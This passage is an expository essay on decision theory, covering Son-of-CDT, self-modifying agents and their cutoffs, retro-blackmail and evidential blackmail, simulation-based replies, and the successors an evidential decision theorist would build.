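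When a CDT parent rewrites itself, the rewrite is the output of its own program, so a good enough predictor with a copy of that program can foresee it. But the parent also treats this rewrite as a cosmic ray that strikes at the cutoff. It assumes that anyone who examines the machine afterwards will find the new program, and that the rewrite makes no difference to what anyone working from the old code concludes.

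### Three ways to predict the same successor

Suppose the cutoff is at 7am, the agent faces the two boxes at 9am, and the predictor is 99% accurate about what the agent will do then. Son-of-CDT's choice depends on where the predictor's information came from.

| What the predictor does | Does the rewrite affect her prediction? | Son-of-CDT's choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans the successor at 8am | Yes | Opaque box only | $990,000 |
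| Scans the parent at 6am and predicts at once | No | Both boxes | $11,000 |
| Saves a copy of the parent just before 7am and runs it at 8:30am | No | Both boxes | $11,000 |

If the predictor scans the successor at 8am, the parent reasons as it did in the earlier example, where the rewrite happened the day before the prediction. If she scanned only the parent, at 6am, the parent treats the contents of the opaque box as settled, so a program that takes both boxes looks $1,000 better. Yudkowsky points out that the predictor knows as much at 6am as at 8am. She foresees the rewrite and expects the same program to be running at 9am, so the two scans differ only in whether the parent thinks it can influence them.

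A CDT parent that rewrites itself at 7am will build a successor that two-boxes against a predictor who scanned the parent at 6am, even if the predictor knew the rewrite was coming. In that case, a parent that installed an unconditional one-boxer would almost certainly find the million in place. But installing a one-boxer at 7am is only evidence of what the predictor concluded at 6am, and CDT ignores such evidence when comparing acts. A parent that did count it would take one box without any rewriting.

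With the saved copy, the predictor makes her prediction an hour and a half after the cutoff. She runs the old copy forward, observes which program it chooses to install, and works out what that program would do, without looking at the actual successor. The parent's own rewrite doesn't affect her prediction, so its successor takes both boxes. If she had made the same prediction at the same time by observing the successor at work, it would have taken one. The difference is due to causal order, not clock time, because the rewrite can influence only events after the cutoff and cannot influence many of those.

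The same holds for copies of the agent. Son-of-CDT cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma with a clone made after 7am but defects against one made at 6am, even though, as Yudkowsky notes, the earlier clone will rewrite itself identically when it gets the chance. It would also defect against an agent that programmers on another continent wrote independently a year later, even if that agent happened to use the same algorithm and so would make the same choice, because the 7am rewrite would have no causal effect on that agent. So "after 7am" in Yudkowsky's summary is shorthand for "as an effect of what the agent did at 7am".

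### When the successor cannot tell how old the scan is

A program may not know where a predictor got her information. As an illustration, suppose the successor faces a predictor who is 99% accurate, and the parent assigns probability q to her having used an old scan and 1 − q to her having scanned the successor. If she used an old scan, the opaque box is full with probability p, whatever the parent installs. At 7am the parent compares two programs:

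- One-boxing: q × p × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $990,000
- Two-boxing: q × (p × $1,000,000 + $1,000) + (1 − q) × $11,000

The unknown p cancels out. Committing to one-boxing is better when

(1 − q) × $980,000 > $1,000

which holds for any q below about 0.999. Slightly more than one chance in a thousand that the predictor has examined the successor itself is therefore enough to make Son-of-CDT leave the $1,000 behind. If the large prize is only ten times the small one, the limit falls to about 0.90.

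The same inequality applies to a parent with a limited choice of successors. Suppose it must either stay as it is or become an unconditional one-boxer, and let q be the share of its future predictors who will use old scans. It becomes the one-boxer unless q is close to 1. To build a successor that two-boxes against old scans and one-boxes against new ones, the parent must be able to write a program that distinguishes the two.

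The successor also earns more if it doesn't know how old the scan is, but the parent does not recognize this. A predictor with an old scan can foresee that an ignorant successor will take one box, so she usually fills it, and the successor averages $990,000 whichever scan she used. Now suppose someone will tell the successor how old the scan is, and the predictor foresees this too. If the scan is old, the successor will take both boxes and average $11,000. With q at one half, the message lowers its average winnings by $489,500. A CDT parent would still pay up to $500 to arrange for the message, because at 7am it counts only the extra $1,000 that the successor could gain half the time.

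### Why later descendants keep the same cutoff

A CDT agent that cannot rewrite itself has, in effect, a cutoff that is always the present moment. The agent would therefore pay to be bound before a prediction is made, but would pay to avoid being bound afterwards.

Son-of-CDT's cutoff stays at 7am. Suppose a predictor scans it at 8am, it can write a successor at 10am, and the boxes arrive at 11am. An ordinary CDT agent at 10am would regard the scan as settled and write a program that takes both boxes. Son-of-CDT writes one that takes only the opaque box, because its parent chose it for how it would act in every later situation, including when it could rewrite itself. If it had been inclined to move the cutoff to 10am, the predictor would have discovered this at 8am and probably left the box empty, which would have cost $979,000 on average. The parent foresees this loss at 7am, so it installs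 a program that keeps the original cutoff and gives it to any agent it builds.

Arbital's *Son of CDT* calls this inherited cutoff a "magic moment" and places Son-of-CDT between CDT and UDT. A UDT agent acts as if it controls everything logically correlated with its acts, while Son-of-CDT acts as if it controls only the correlated things that are causally downstream of its creation.

Son-of-CDT is therefore reflectively stable, unlike CDT. It has no reason to replace itself with a program that decides differently, even in cases where it does badly, such as blackmail by someone who holds the parent's source code. Its behavior also depends permanently on when the original agent happened to gain the ability to rewrite itself. If two agents have the same goals and the same knowledge of the world, but one first gained that ability at 7am and the other at 9am, they will respond differently to an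 8am scan.

### One algorithm, or whatever the environment rewards

Logical decision theorists usually use "Son-of-CDT" to mean the specific algorithm in Yudkowsky's summary, though he says only that "in general we think" a CDT agent would build it. The argument for a single algorithm is that the parent only needs to expect that some predictions will depend on its successor's code and others will not. It does not need a list of the problems the successor will face, so CDT agents with very different goals and expectations should all write much the same rule.

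The opposing view is that Son-of-CDT could be almost any program. It is defined only as the program with the best expected effects, and those effects depend on the parent's beliefs about its environment, including what kinds of other agents it expects its successor to meet.

Upsilon, a predictor Yudkowsky invented to illustrate unfairness, supports this view. It puts the million in the opaque box only for agents who choose between "one-boxing" and "two-boxing" by taking whichever comes first in the alphabet. An agent that one-boxes for any other reason finds the box empty. A CDT parent that expected Upsilon to scan its successor would have the successor choose alphabetically in that situation. If the parent expected most of the successor's prospects to depend on predictors like this, it might build a successor that made all its choices alphabetically.

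The definite algorithm is right for problems that are fair in the functional decision theorist's sense. In those problems, any two programs that behave alike do equally well, so the parent has no reason to care how its successor reaches its choices. The derivation of the cutoff then shows how the successor should treat each prediction. When other agents reward or punish the reasoning behind a choice, the parent will add special clauses to suit them. For Upsilon, one clause is enough, because its condition covers only one choice. The summary is best read as describing what CDT agents would build if nobody they expected to meet cared about their methods.

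The disagreement affects how much anyone can predict about the successor's dealings with other agents. The argument that others could exploit the successor in bargaining depends on knowing roughly what it will be like. A defender can answer that a parent that expects exploiters to inspect its successor will build whatever program they leave alone. This answer works only if the exploiters respond to the successor itself. If they respond to the parent's code instead, the parent sees no benefit in adapting the successor to them. CDT parents in different environments could therefore build very different programs, but none would choose a program for the sake of predictions that installing it does not affect.

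Even the definite algorithm is only as precise as CDT. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* notes that it is not obvious how to draw a causal graph with an agent's action as a single node, since the action comes from a large collection of transistors. Drawing a boundary around the agent is even harder when it runs on several machines, and a successor may then have no single cutoff. Suppose the new program reaches one machine at 7:00 and another at 7:05. A predictor who copies the second machine's code at 7:02 gets the old program, and whether the rewrite affects her forecast depends on what else she can see.

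### Son of X and updatelessness

More generally, *Son of X* is the program that an agent following decision theory X would choose to turn itself into.

Defining a decision theory this way is unsatisfying for two reasons. First, we cannot directly infer how Son of X will act from how X chooses. We have to work out which program a follower of X would install and then study that program, which is usually less well understood than X. Second, the definition provides no independent reason to favor the resulting program. The philosophical case for CDT does not directly support a program that takes one box if the scan is at 8am and two if it is at 6am. Anyone with good independent reasons to favor such a program would probably have given it its own name. Neither objection shows that building a CDT agent would be a mistake, since someone who trusts the agent's other decisions might also trust its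 choice of successor.

When X is an agent whose computing power grows over time, Son of X appears to be the same thing as an updateless version of X. The argument starts from a difficulty with setting observations aside, as UDT requires. An agent can observe mathematical facts, such as the millionth digit of π. Keeping the digit from the agent does not solve the problem, because it may calculate the digit while working out which policy is best.

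One solution is to give the part of the agent that chooses the policy a small, fixed amount of computing power. Facts too hard for it to calculate then count as observations, and the policy specifies what to do for each way they might turn out. The policy can be a single program that calculates these facts and responds to them, rather than a list of responses. Choosing a policy this way therefore means that a weak agent selects the program it will run once it has more computing power. A weak agent that rewrites itself because it expects to grow stronger does the same thing, so the later program is both the updateless version of the earlier agent and its "son".

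Suppose a CDT parent is choosing its successor's program at 7am. At 8am someone will read the program, and at 9am she will calculate the millionth digit of π. If the digit is odd, she will give the successor $10,000, provided its program would have paid her $100 had the digit been even. The parent cannot calculate the digit and thinks odd and even are equally likely. A program that pays is therefore worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, so the parent installs it. If the successor later calculates that the digit is even, it still pays the $100. A more powerful parent that already knew at 7am that the digit was even would have installed a program that refuses to pay.

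The equivalence does not make Son-of-CDT the same as UDT, because it does not specify which theory the weak agent uses to select its program. Discussions of UDT often assume EDT. If the weak agent uses CDT, the later program evaluates policies without using what it has learned since the cutoff, but it still defects against a clone made before the cutoff.

Someone also has to decide how much the weak agent should calculate before it chooses. If it calculates too little, its estimates may be so poor that it commits itself to a terrible program. But if it calculates too much, it may learn facts, such as what a rival has already committed to, that leave it in a worse bargaining position than if it had committed first.

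## Predictions made from the original source code

Son-of-CDT treats as fixed any prediction that its parent's rewrite could not affect. Someone with a copy of the parent's code can exploit this, and the standard example is blackmail. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes two blackmail cases that differ in which version of the code the blackmailer has read. With enough notice, a CDT agent would protect itself in one case but turn down free protection in the other.

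### Counterfactual blackmail

In *counterfactual blackmail*, an AI has grown rich by trading stocks. A researcher gets hold of its source code, which lets her predict its actions perfectly. She has also written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the AI at least $150 million each. Once she releases it, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the AI can stop it only by wiring her $100 million. She is very risk-averse, so she releases the virus only if she is quite sure that the AI will pay.

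A CDT agent that learns of the virus pays the $100 million, because it would otherwise lose at least $150 million. The researcher released the virus because she knew the agent would pay, and she would not have targeted an agent that was going to refuse.

The same CDT agent would act differently if it had some warning. Suppose it learns that she is about to steal its code, and it can first install a patch that makes it refuse to pay. She will find the patch in the code she steals, so installing it causes her not to release the virus. If the agent is otherwise certain to face blackmail, it will pay up to $100 million for the patch. A version of CDT that chooses whole policies doesn't need the patch, because it identifies refusal as the better policy and sticks to it when the virus appears.

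### Retro-blackmail

*Retro-blackmail* differs in that the researcher has the agent's original code, from before it ever rewrote itself. After she gets this code, but before she decides about the virus, the agent can install the patch. She knows this, so she has to predict from the original code whether the agent will install it.

The patch would still protect the agent. If the original program is one that patches itself when it can, the researcher will see this in the code and leave the virus alone. But a CDT agent declines the patch, even for free, for the following reasons:

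1. The researcher's decision depends on what the copy in her possession would do.
2. Nothing the agent does now affects that copy. The agent therefore assigns some probability r to the copy leaving itself unpatched, and uses the same r for both of its own options.
3. With probability r, the researcher will release the virus whatever the agent does. A patched agent will then refuse and lose $150 million, while an unpatched one will pay and lose $100 million.
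4. If she does not release the virus, the patch makes no difference.

The expected loss is $150 million × r with the patch and $100 million × r without it, so the patch looks worse unless r is zero. The agent can foresee that it will decline the patch, and the copy runs the same program, so the agent should expect the copy to decline too. With r at 1, the agent would pay almost $50 million to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein use $49 million. Paying that and then the ransom costs $149 million, which is $1 million less than the agent's expected loss with the patch.

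The agent would decline the patch even before the researcher steals the code, as long as she is going to steal the original version and not the current one. Any successor that a CDT agent would build has the same weakness, because the original code predates the cutoff. The version of CDT that chooses policies refuses counterfactual blackmail, but it still pays in retro-blackmail because it too treats the copy's behavior as independent of its own.

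An agent that uses logical counterfactuals reaches the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The copy is running the same program as the agent on the same question, so the agent expects it to reach the same answer. If the agent installs the patch, so will the copy, the researcher will foresee a refusal, and the agent will lose nothing. If the agent declines, so will the copy, and the agent will lose $100 million. The CDT agent would pay $49 million to avoid the patch, but this agent would pay nearly $100 million to get it. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that endorses this reasoning.

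### Who could carry out the threat

The developer is the most obvious holder of an AI system's original code, along with any employee who can read the backups. A thief could also have it, as could anyone who downloaded the system if the developer published it. A CDT agent that refuses the patch would still have a reason to destroy these copies, because doing so would causally prevent the prediction. This might not be enough, because someone who knew only that the system began as a CDT agent could go through the four steps above and conclude that it would not patch itself.

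Perfect prediction requires more than the code. When Neal considers a predictor who runs a duplicate of an AI, he assumes that both are in the same artificial environment, with no outside input. A system that trades on the stock market constantly receives outside input. The researcher would have to guess what the system had seen since the copy was made, and whether anyone else had altered the system.

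She doesn't need to be certain, however. If she cares only about her average winnings, and p is the probability that the agent will pay, releasing the virus is worthwhile when

p × $100 million > (1 − p) × $150 million

which holds for any p above 0.6. Aversion to risk raises this threshold. Elsewhere in their paper, Soares and Fallenstein imagine programmers who can predict their own system with 90% accuracy. A programmer who was 90% sure of payment would expect to make $75 million.

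The threshold depends on how much a refusal would cost the blackmailer. If the virus would cost her only $1 million, a 1% chance of payment would be enough, and she might threaten even agents that she expected to refuse, so a reputation for refusing would be worth less. If a is the probability that she threatens an agent that would pay, and b is the probability that she threatens one that would refuse, then paying costs $100 million × a on average and refusing costs $150 million × b. Refusing is therefore the better policy only if b is less than two-thirds of a. Soares and Fallenstein's example easily satisfies this condition because the virus costs the blackmailer as much as it costs the agent.

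One might also suspect that the result depends on how someone draws the causal graph. Sjölander complains that decision theorists tend to use such graphs as informal aids when they should treat them as mathematical objects. He recommends writing an equation for each variable. For retro-blackmail, the equations would be:

- Copy's choice := f(original code)
- Agent's choice := f(original code)
- Threat := g(copy's choice)
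- Loss := h(threat, agent's choice)

To evaluate the patch, a CDT agent deletes the second equation and sets its own choice to "patch". The first equation stays, so the threat is as likely as before. Adding more detail to the graph does not change this as long as the copy's choice and the agent's choice remain separate events and neither causes the other. Merging the two choices into one variable would reverse this conclusion, but then the agent would be using functional decision theory. Intervening on the original code would also reverse it, but the agent did not write that code and cannot go back and change it.

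The graph can affect the probability the agent assigns to the copy declining, and so how much the agent would pay to avoid the patch. Soares and Fallenstein's figure of $49 million is based on a probability of 1. The equations also rely on the agent knowing which of the two choices it is making. The agent may not know this if the researcher makes her forecast by running the original code.

### The agent may be the simulation

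By 2006, both Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had argued that a CDT agent that might be the predictor's simulation should take one box in Newcomb's problem. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) explains why reliable prediction would require a simulation. A person could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an odd number of letters, so the predictor would need, in effect, a second copy of her.

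Let s be the agent's probability that it is the simulation. If it is, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. If it is the real agent, taking one box costs it $1,000. A CDT agent takes one box when

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000

or whenever s is greater than 1 in 1,001. Neal sets s at one half, which makes one-boxing better by $499,500. This figure does not depend on the predictor's accuracy, because the agent holds the other instance's choice fixed. Two instances make the decision, so the total gain if both take one box is $999,000, exactly the difference between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

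The same reasoning applies to retro-blackmail if the researcher runs the original code to see whether it installs the patch. The real agent's losses are then as follows, in millions of dollars.

| This instance is | The other instance | Loss if this one patches | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Does not patch | 150 | 100 |
| Real | Patches | 0 | 0 |
| The simulation | Does not patch | 0 | 100 |
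| The simulation | Patches | 0 | 150 |

Suppose the agent expects the other instance not to patch. Patching saves $100 million if this instance is the simulation and costs $50 million if it is real. If s is the probability that it is the simulation, the agent patches when 100s > 50(1 − s), or when s is above one third. When s is one half, the agent expects to gain $25 million by patching, so the same CDT agent that would have paid $49 million to avoid the patch now installs it.

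If the agent is unsure whether the other instance will patch, and r is again the probability that the other instance will not, the threshold falls to r/3. An agent that is certain the other will patch therefore patches too, as long as it sees any chance that it is the simulation. If that chance is below one third, both instances patch when each expects the other to patch, and neither does when each expects the other to decline.

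This reply also changes what Son-of-CDT does. If a predictor saves the parent's code just before 7am and runs it at 8:30am, a parent choosing its successor cannot be sure whether it is the 7am original or the 8:30am run. Its choice might therefore affect the prediction, which had seemed to be beyond its influence. If it assigns a probability of more than 1 in 1,001 to being the 8:30am run, it will build a successor that takes one box against this predictor. The cutoff would then matter only for predictions made without running the parent.

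### What the simulation reply assumes

The reply requires the simulated agent to care about what happens to the real one. Neal considers a simulated participant who cares only about herself. The predictor will presumably switch her off whatever she chooses, so she should choose as if she were real, which by CDT's standard means taking both boxes. He finds it bizarre that she would not care about the real participant, since their thoughts are nearly identical and she never knows which of the two she is. Whether a simulated AI would care about the real one depends on how its designers specify its goals. If the goal is money in a particular real account, every run of the program shares it, but if each run values a reward signal that it receives separately, the simulation has nothing to gain by helping.

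The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is real or simulated. Neal assumes that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious. He is less sure about AI participants, since it is unclear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one, and he doubts that the right decision for an AI must be the same as for a human. In retro-blackmail, the original code contains nothing that the agent has learned since, so the researcher would have to supply years of plausible experience. If her simulation is crude, an agent with a long and detailed history can conclude that it is almost certainly real. The argument would then still work in Newcomb's problem, where a 0.2% probability of being simulated is enough, but not in retro-blackmail, where the agent may need more than 33%.

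The blackmailer can raise this threshold by asking for less. If she demands $D million to prevent a loss of $150 million, an agent that expects the other instance not to patch will do so itself only when

s > (150 − D) / 150

With s at one half, it patches against any demand above $75 million. A demand of $70 million would succeed, because paying it would cost the real agent too little for patching to seem worth the risk.

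Running more than one simulation causes a different problem. Neal considers a predictor who simulates the participant three times and goes by the majority. A single simulated choice then matters only if the other two disagree. If the agent expects every other instance to take one box with probability p, its gain from taking one box is

¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

When p is zero, this comes to −$250. An agent that expects its other instances to take both boxes will therefore do the same, and the real one will leave with $1,000. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns eight cents more than $1,000,000 on average. CDT permits both policies, depending on what the agent expects of its other instances.

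### Predictors who do not simulate

If a blackmailer works out what the original code will do without running it, there is no simulation that the agent could be. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) investigates whether the reply can cover such cases. The paper looks for beliefs a CDT agent could have about which instance it is that would lead it to follow the *ex ante optimal policy*, the policy with the best expected result as judged in advance, given that predictions vary with the policy. This standard is evidential, and in Newcomb's problem it favors taking one box.

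A predictor who is only 75% accurate might toss a coin, fill the box at random if it lands heads, and simulate the agent if it lands tails. The probability that the agent is the simulation then depends on how one answers the Sleeping Beauty problem, a long-disputed puzzle in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice. "Halfers" would put the probability at one quarter and "thirders" at one third. Both are far above 1 in 1,001, so the agent takes one box.

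Cooper and colleagues prove that this method works whenever someone could reproduce the predictor's behavior by sampling the agent's choice a fixed number of times and responding to the results. The ex ante optimal policy is then always one of the policies that a CDT agent with thirder beliefs would accept, meaning that an agent that expects to follow the policy everywhere sees no gain in departing from it in any single decision. Some predictors respond in ways that no fixed number of samples can reproduce, but if the response varies continuously with the agent's policy, more samples can approximate it more closely.

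Their most general method, "Generalised Generalised Thirding", does without simulations. The agent gives itself some probability of being each part of the world that depends on its policy, and this probability is higher for parts that respond more strongly to small changes in the policy. Suppose the 75% predictor relies on analysis alone. The agent can give itself an even chance of being her forecast, and assume that in this role its choice of one box raises the probability of the million from 25% to 75%. Taking one box is then better by

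0.5 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $249,500

Cooper and colleagues prove that if every such response varies smoothly with the agent's policy, the ex ante optimal policy is again one that the agent accepts. In retro-blackmail, an agent that thought it had an even chance of being a perfect forecaster's simulation would install the patch to refuse a demand for $100 million.

The proof does not guarantee that the agent will choose the best policy, because the agent may also accept others. In one of their examples, the twins Dorothea and Theodora play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora chooses twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Each twin gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Dorothea can represent each of Theodora's choices as the result of running three simulations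 of Dorothea and following the majority five times out of six. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she gives herself a 6/7 chance of being a simulation. She then accepts three policies: always defecting, cooperating about 36% of the time, and cooperating about 88% of the time. The last is the best policy, averaging about 2.19, and cooperating 36% of the time is the worst, at about 1.68.

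The results also require the instances to randomize independently. Cooper and colleagues describe a version of the Adversarial Offer in which the seller simulates the buyer and puts $3 in a box that the simulated buyer did not take. If the real and simulated buyers cannot randomize separately, as when two runs of a program share a random seed, the best policy is to buy nothing. A CDT buyer never follows this policy, because the box that the simulation is less likely to take always seems worth more than its price.

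The other obstacle is sudden jumps in a predictor's response. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem with such a jump in which a CDT agent rejects the one optimal policy. The agent rejects it under any theory that gives some probability to being each exact copy that might exist, and none to being in situations that cannot arise. The researcher in retro-blackmail could easily respond in jumps. Suppose she reads the exact probability of payment from the code and releases the virus only if that probability is above 60%. If the agent is certain to leave itself unpatched, a slightly higher chance of patching would not change her decision, so Cooper and colleagues' method gives the agent no reason to patch. If the agent is certain to patch, it has no reason to stop, since no threat will come. Both policies are therefore acceptable under the method, but only patching protects the agent.

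It is also unclear whether the agent has any reason to hold these beliefs apart from the results they produce. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act exactly as it does, whatever it is made of. They acknowledge in an appendix that the timing problem remains without such beliefs. If a predictor works from someone's genes, a causal decision theorist who makes a commitment at any time after birth will commit to taking both boxes. An AI's original source code plays the same role as the genes. Neal does not extend the simulation reply to predictors who rely on statistics. By his reasoning, a CDT agent could have grounds to patch itself against a blackmailer who runs its original code, but presumably not against one who reads the code and works out what the agent would do.

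## Evidential decision theorists and self-modification

A CDT agent declines the patch against retro-blackmail because it ignores the evidence its own choice gives about what the copy of its code will do. An EDT agent uses that evidence and would install the patch. It still has reasons to replace itself, because once it has observed a fact, its choices no longer count as evidence about that fact. After an observation, it can therefore make a choice that it would have given up some utility to rule out beforehand.

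### Evidential blackmail

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* illustrates the problem with *evidential blackmail*, which other writers call XOR blackmail after the logical operation "exclusive or". An AI that trades stocks hears a rumor about the head of a company it has invested in. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force him to resign and cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumor is true. She also has the AI's source code, which lets her predict its actions perfectly. She sends it a message asking for $100 million if exactly one of these statements is true:

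- There is no scandal, and the AI will pay on receiving the message.
- There is a scandal, and the AI will not pay on receiving the message.

The message describes this procedure but does not include which of the statements is true. An EDT agent that reads the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, and that if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal.

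Before the message arrives, the two possible dispositions look very different:

- Disposed to pay: 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million expected loss
- Disposed to refuse: 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million expected loss

An agent that would pay receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always. Before any message arrives, the agent's disposition is no evidence about the scandal, so an EDT agent compares paying and refusing correctly and would spend up to $99.6 million to bind itself to refusing. Once it has read the message, it would spend up to $50 million to stop anyone from binding it to refuse.

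A CDT agent does not need to bind itself, because it treats the scandal as independent of the payment and refuses anyway. Its expected loss is $0.6 million. The case therefore supports Lewis's complaint that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis but think he chose the wrong example. He relied on Newcomb's problem, but FDT also takes one box there, and it does not manage the news. Of the three theories, only EDT pays in evidential blackmail.

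The researcher's accuracy matters more here than in Newcomb's problem. Scandals are so rare that an agent that refuses could attribute the message to a wrong prediction. With the figures above, an EDT agent pays only if the researcher's predictions are right more than about 99.8% of the time. Smaller demands require much less accuracy. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the rumor is about termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage, and the demand is for $1,000. If that rumor also had a 0.4% chance of being true, an EDT agent would pay at an accuracy of about 53%.

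### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

EDT and CDT both fail in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver will rescue an agent from the desert only if she believes it will pay her $1,000 in the city. Once an EDT agent reaches the city, it knows that it is safe. Paying would then give it no further evidence of a rescue and would leave it $1,000 poorer, so it doesn't pay. Either agent would cut its expected loss by $979,010 if it bound itself to paying while still in the desert.

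Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes has the same structure. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, and committing in advance to leave the $1,000 is again worth $979,010 to it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the two problems precisely equivalent. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to the presentation, since one story involves a death in the desert and a debt of gratitude, and the other involves money left in a box.

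In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, an EDT agent takes one box without needing to bind itself in advance. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) adds a contract to this problem. The agent can pay $300,000 to commit itself to a $2,000 penalty for taking both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the predictor has not yet made her prediction. An EDT agent does not sign, because it expects to take one box anyway.

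Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that may look inside the opaque box before choosing. A CDT agent is indifferent, since it will take both boxes whatever it sees. An EDT agent refuses to look because it knows it would then take both boxes and the predictor would have foreseen this. With a 99% accurate predictor, it would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box shut. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a serious objection to EDT, since economists usually hold that a rational agent never expects free information to make it worse off.

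Treating more of the agent's behavior as evidence does not solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues define two versions of EDT for agents that make a series of choices. An *action-evidential* agent treats only its next act as evidence, while a *policy-evidential* agent treats its whole plan for the future as evidence. Both refuse to look in the box, because they would take what they saw there as given.

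An EDT agent can lose money even without a predictor. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which EDT agents, whether halfers or thirders, accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. The argument assumes that an agent's choice is evidence about what it would do in situations where its information is different but symmetric. An agent that foresaw the whole series would do better to commit in advance to declining it.

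### The successor of an EDT agent

Suppose again that the parent chooses its successor at a cutoff T of 7am. An EDT parent installs the program π that maximizes

Σ P_T(o | install π) × U(o)

This formula has "install π" where son-of-CDT's has "do(run π from T on)". A CDT parent's probability for a prediction varies with π only if installing π can affect the prediction, while an EDT parent's varies whenever installing π is evidence about the prediction, even if someone made it years ago. The EDT parent's probability stops varying once it knows what the prediction was, because if P_T(M) = 1, then P_T(M | install π) = 1 for every program π it might install.

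The two successors therefore have different blind spots:

| Situation | Son-of-CDT | Successor of an EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor scanned the parent at 6am; the opaque box is still shut | Takes both boxes | Takes the opaque box only |
| Predictor scanned the parent at 6am; the parent saw the million at 6:30am | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |
| Predictor scans the successor at 8am; the successor sees the million at 9am | Leaves the $1,000 | Leaves the $1,000 |
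| Evidential blackmail message reached the parent at 6:30am; the deadline is 9am | Refuses | Pays |
| Evidential blackmail message reaches the successor at 9am | Refuses | Refuses |

The EDT agent's successor also cooperates with a clone made at 6am, and it can cooperate with similar agents that its parent never affected.

Partial knowledge weakens the link gradually. Suppose the parent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the 6am predictor filled the opaque box, and then an informant who is right 99% of the time tells it the box is full. Installing a one-boxer is now worth about $999,900 and installing a two-boxer $501,000, so the parent still chooses the one-boxer. It switches only if the informant's accuracy reaches about 99.999%.

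The timing of the cutoff matters less to an EDT agent than to a CDT agent. If an EDT agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 9am instead of 7am, it loses nothing by the delay as long as it learns nothing relevant in between. But it has a reason to avoid news until it has rewritten itself. In a discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, one commenter describes a similar modification that would make an agent updateless relative to the beliefs it held when it made the change. The commenter leaves open whether an agent should fix its outlook at that moment, return to an earlier one, or keep its original decision theory despite that theory's apparent irrationality.

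### Retro-blackmail and "similar reasons"

Soares and Fallenstein remark that EDT is also unstable under self-modification "for similar reasons", but they work out the details only for CDT. They object to the program a CDT agent would build mainly because it gives in to retro-blackmail, in which a researcher predicts from the agent's original code whether the agent will patch itself. An EDT agent handles this case differently.

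Suppose no threat has arrived yet, and let c be the probability that the copy of the original code makes the same choice about the patch as the agent does. The expected losses are:

- Install the patch: (1 − c) × $150 million
- Decline the patch: c × $100 million

Installing the patch is better whenever c is above 0.6. The copy runs the same program on the same question, so c should be close to 1. An EDT agent therefore values the patch about as highly as an agent that uses logical counterfactuals does. Having the older code doesn't help the blackmailer.

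If the virus is already out, the agent knows that the copy declined. Installing the patch now means losing $150 million instead of $100 million, so an EDT agent that missed its earlier opportunity declines the patch and pays.

The remark is therefore right about the form of the instability. Like CDT, EDT has an optimization target that shifts while the agent's preferences stay the same, and the agent later resists a change it would have welcomed earlier. The remark is also right about the cause in Parfit's hitchhiker, the transparent boxes and counterfactual blackmail, since CDT and EDT both evaluate acts in light of what the agent has observed.

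In other cases, CDT and EDT agents are exploited for different reasons. A CDT agent gives in to retro-blackmail because it ignores a correlation that it cannot influence causally, a mistake an EDT agent does not make. An EDT agent pays in evidential blackmail because it acts on a correlation that a CDT agent ignores. A blackmailer needs only the parent's code to exploit Son-of-CDT, but to exploit an EDT agent's successor she has to get her message to the parent before the cutoff.

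### Tickles and ratification

The tickle defense, which lets an EDT agent smoke in the smoking lesion problem, comes from the philosopher Ellery Eells. He argued in 1984 that an agent with enough self-knowledge usually cannot manage the news, since a hidden cause affects what she does only through her beliefs and desires. If K is everything she knows about these, then

P(lesion | K, smoke) = P(lesion | K, refrain)

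The defense does not help in evidential blackmail, where the correlation does not come from hidden motives. The scandal and the agent's disposition are independent until the message arrives, but whether it arrives depends on both, so anyone who has read it can infer one from the other. Yudkowsky and Soares note that an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays.

In 1983, Richard Jeffrey proposed *ratification*, which requires an agent to choose an option that still looks best once she assumes she has decided on it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who assumes she has decided on one box expects the million to be there, and would gain $1,000 by taking both boxes at the last moment. One-boxing therefore fails the test, and two-boxing passes.

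Yudkowsky and Soares claim that ratification does not help in evidential blackmail either, because an agent that knows it will pay still prefers to pay. This is correct if the researcher foresees the final act, including any last-minute change of mind, since refusing after receiving the message then always means there is a scandal. But if she foresees only the decision, an agent that has decided to pay can infer from the message that there is no scandal, and would save $100 million by not paying after all. In that case, only refusing passes the ratification test. However, an agent that uses this test also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it has the same reason as a CDT agent to rewrite itself before the prediction.

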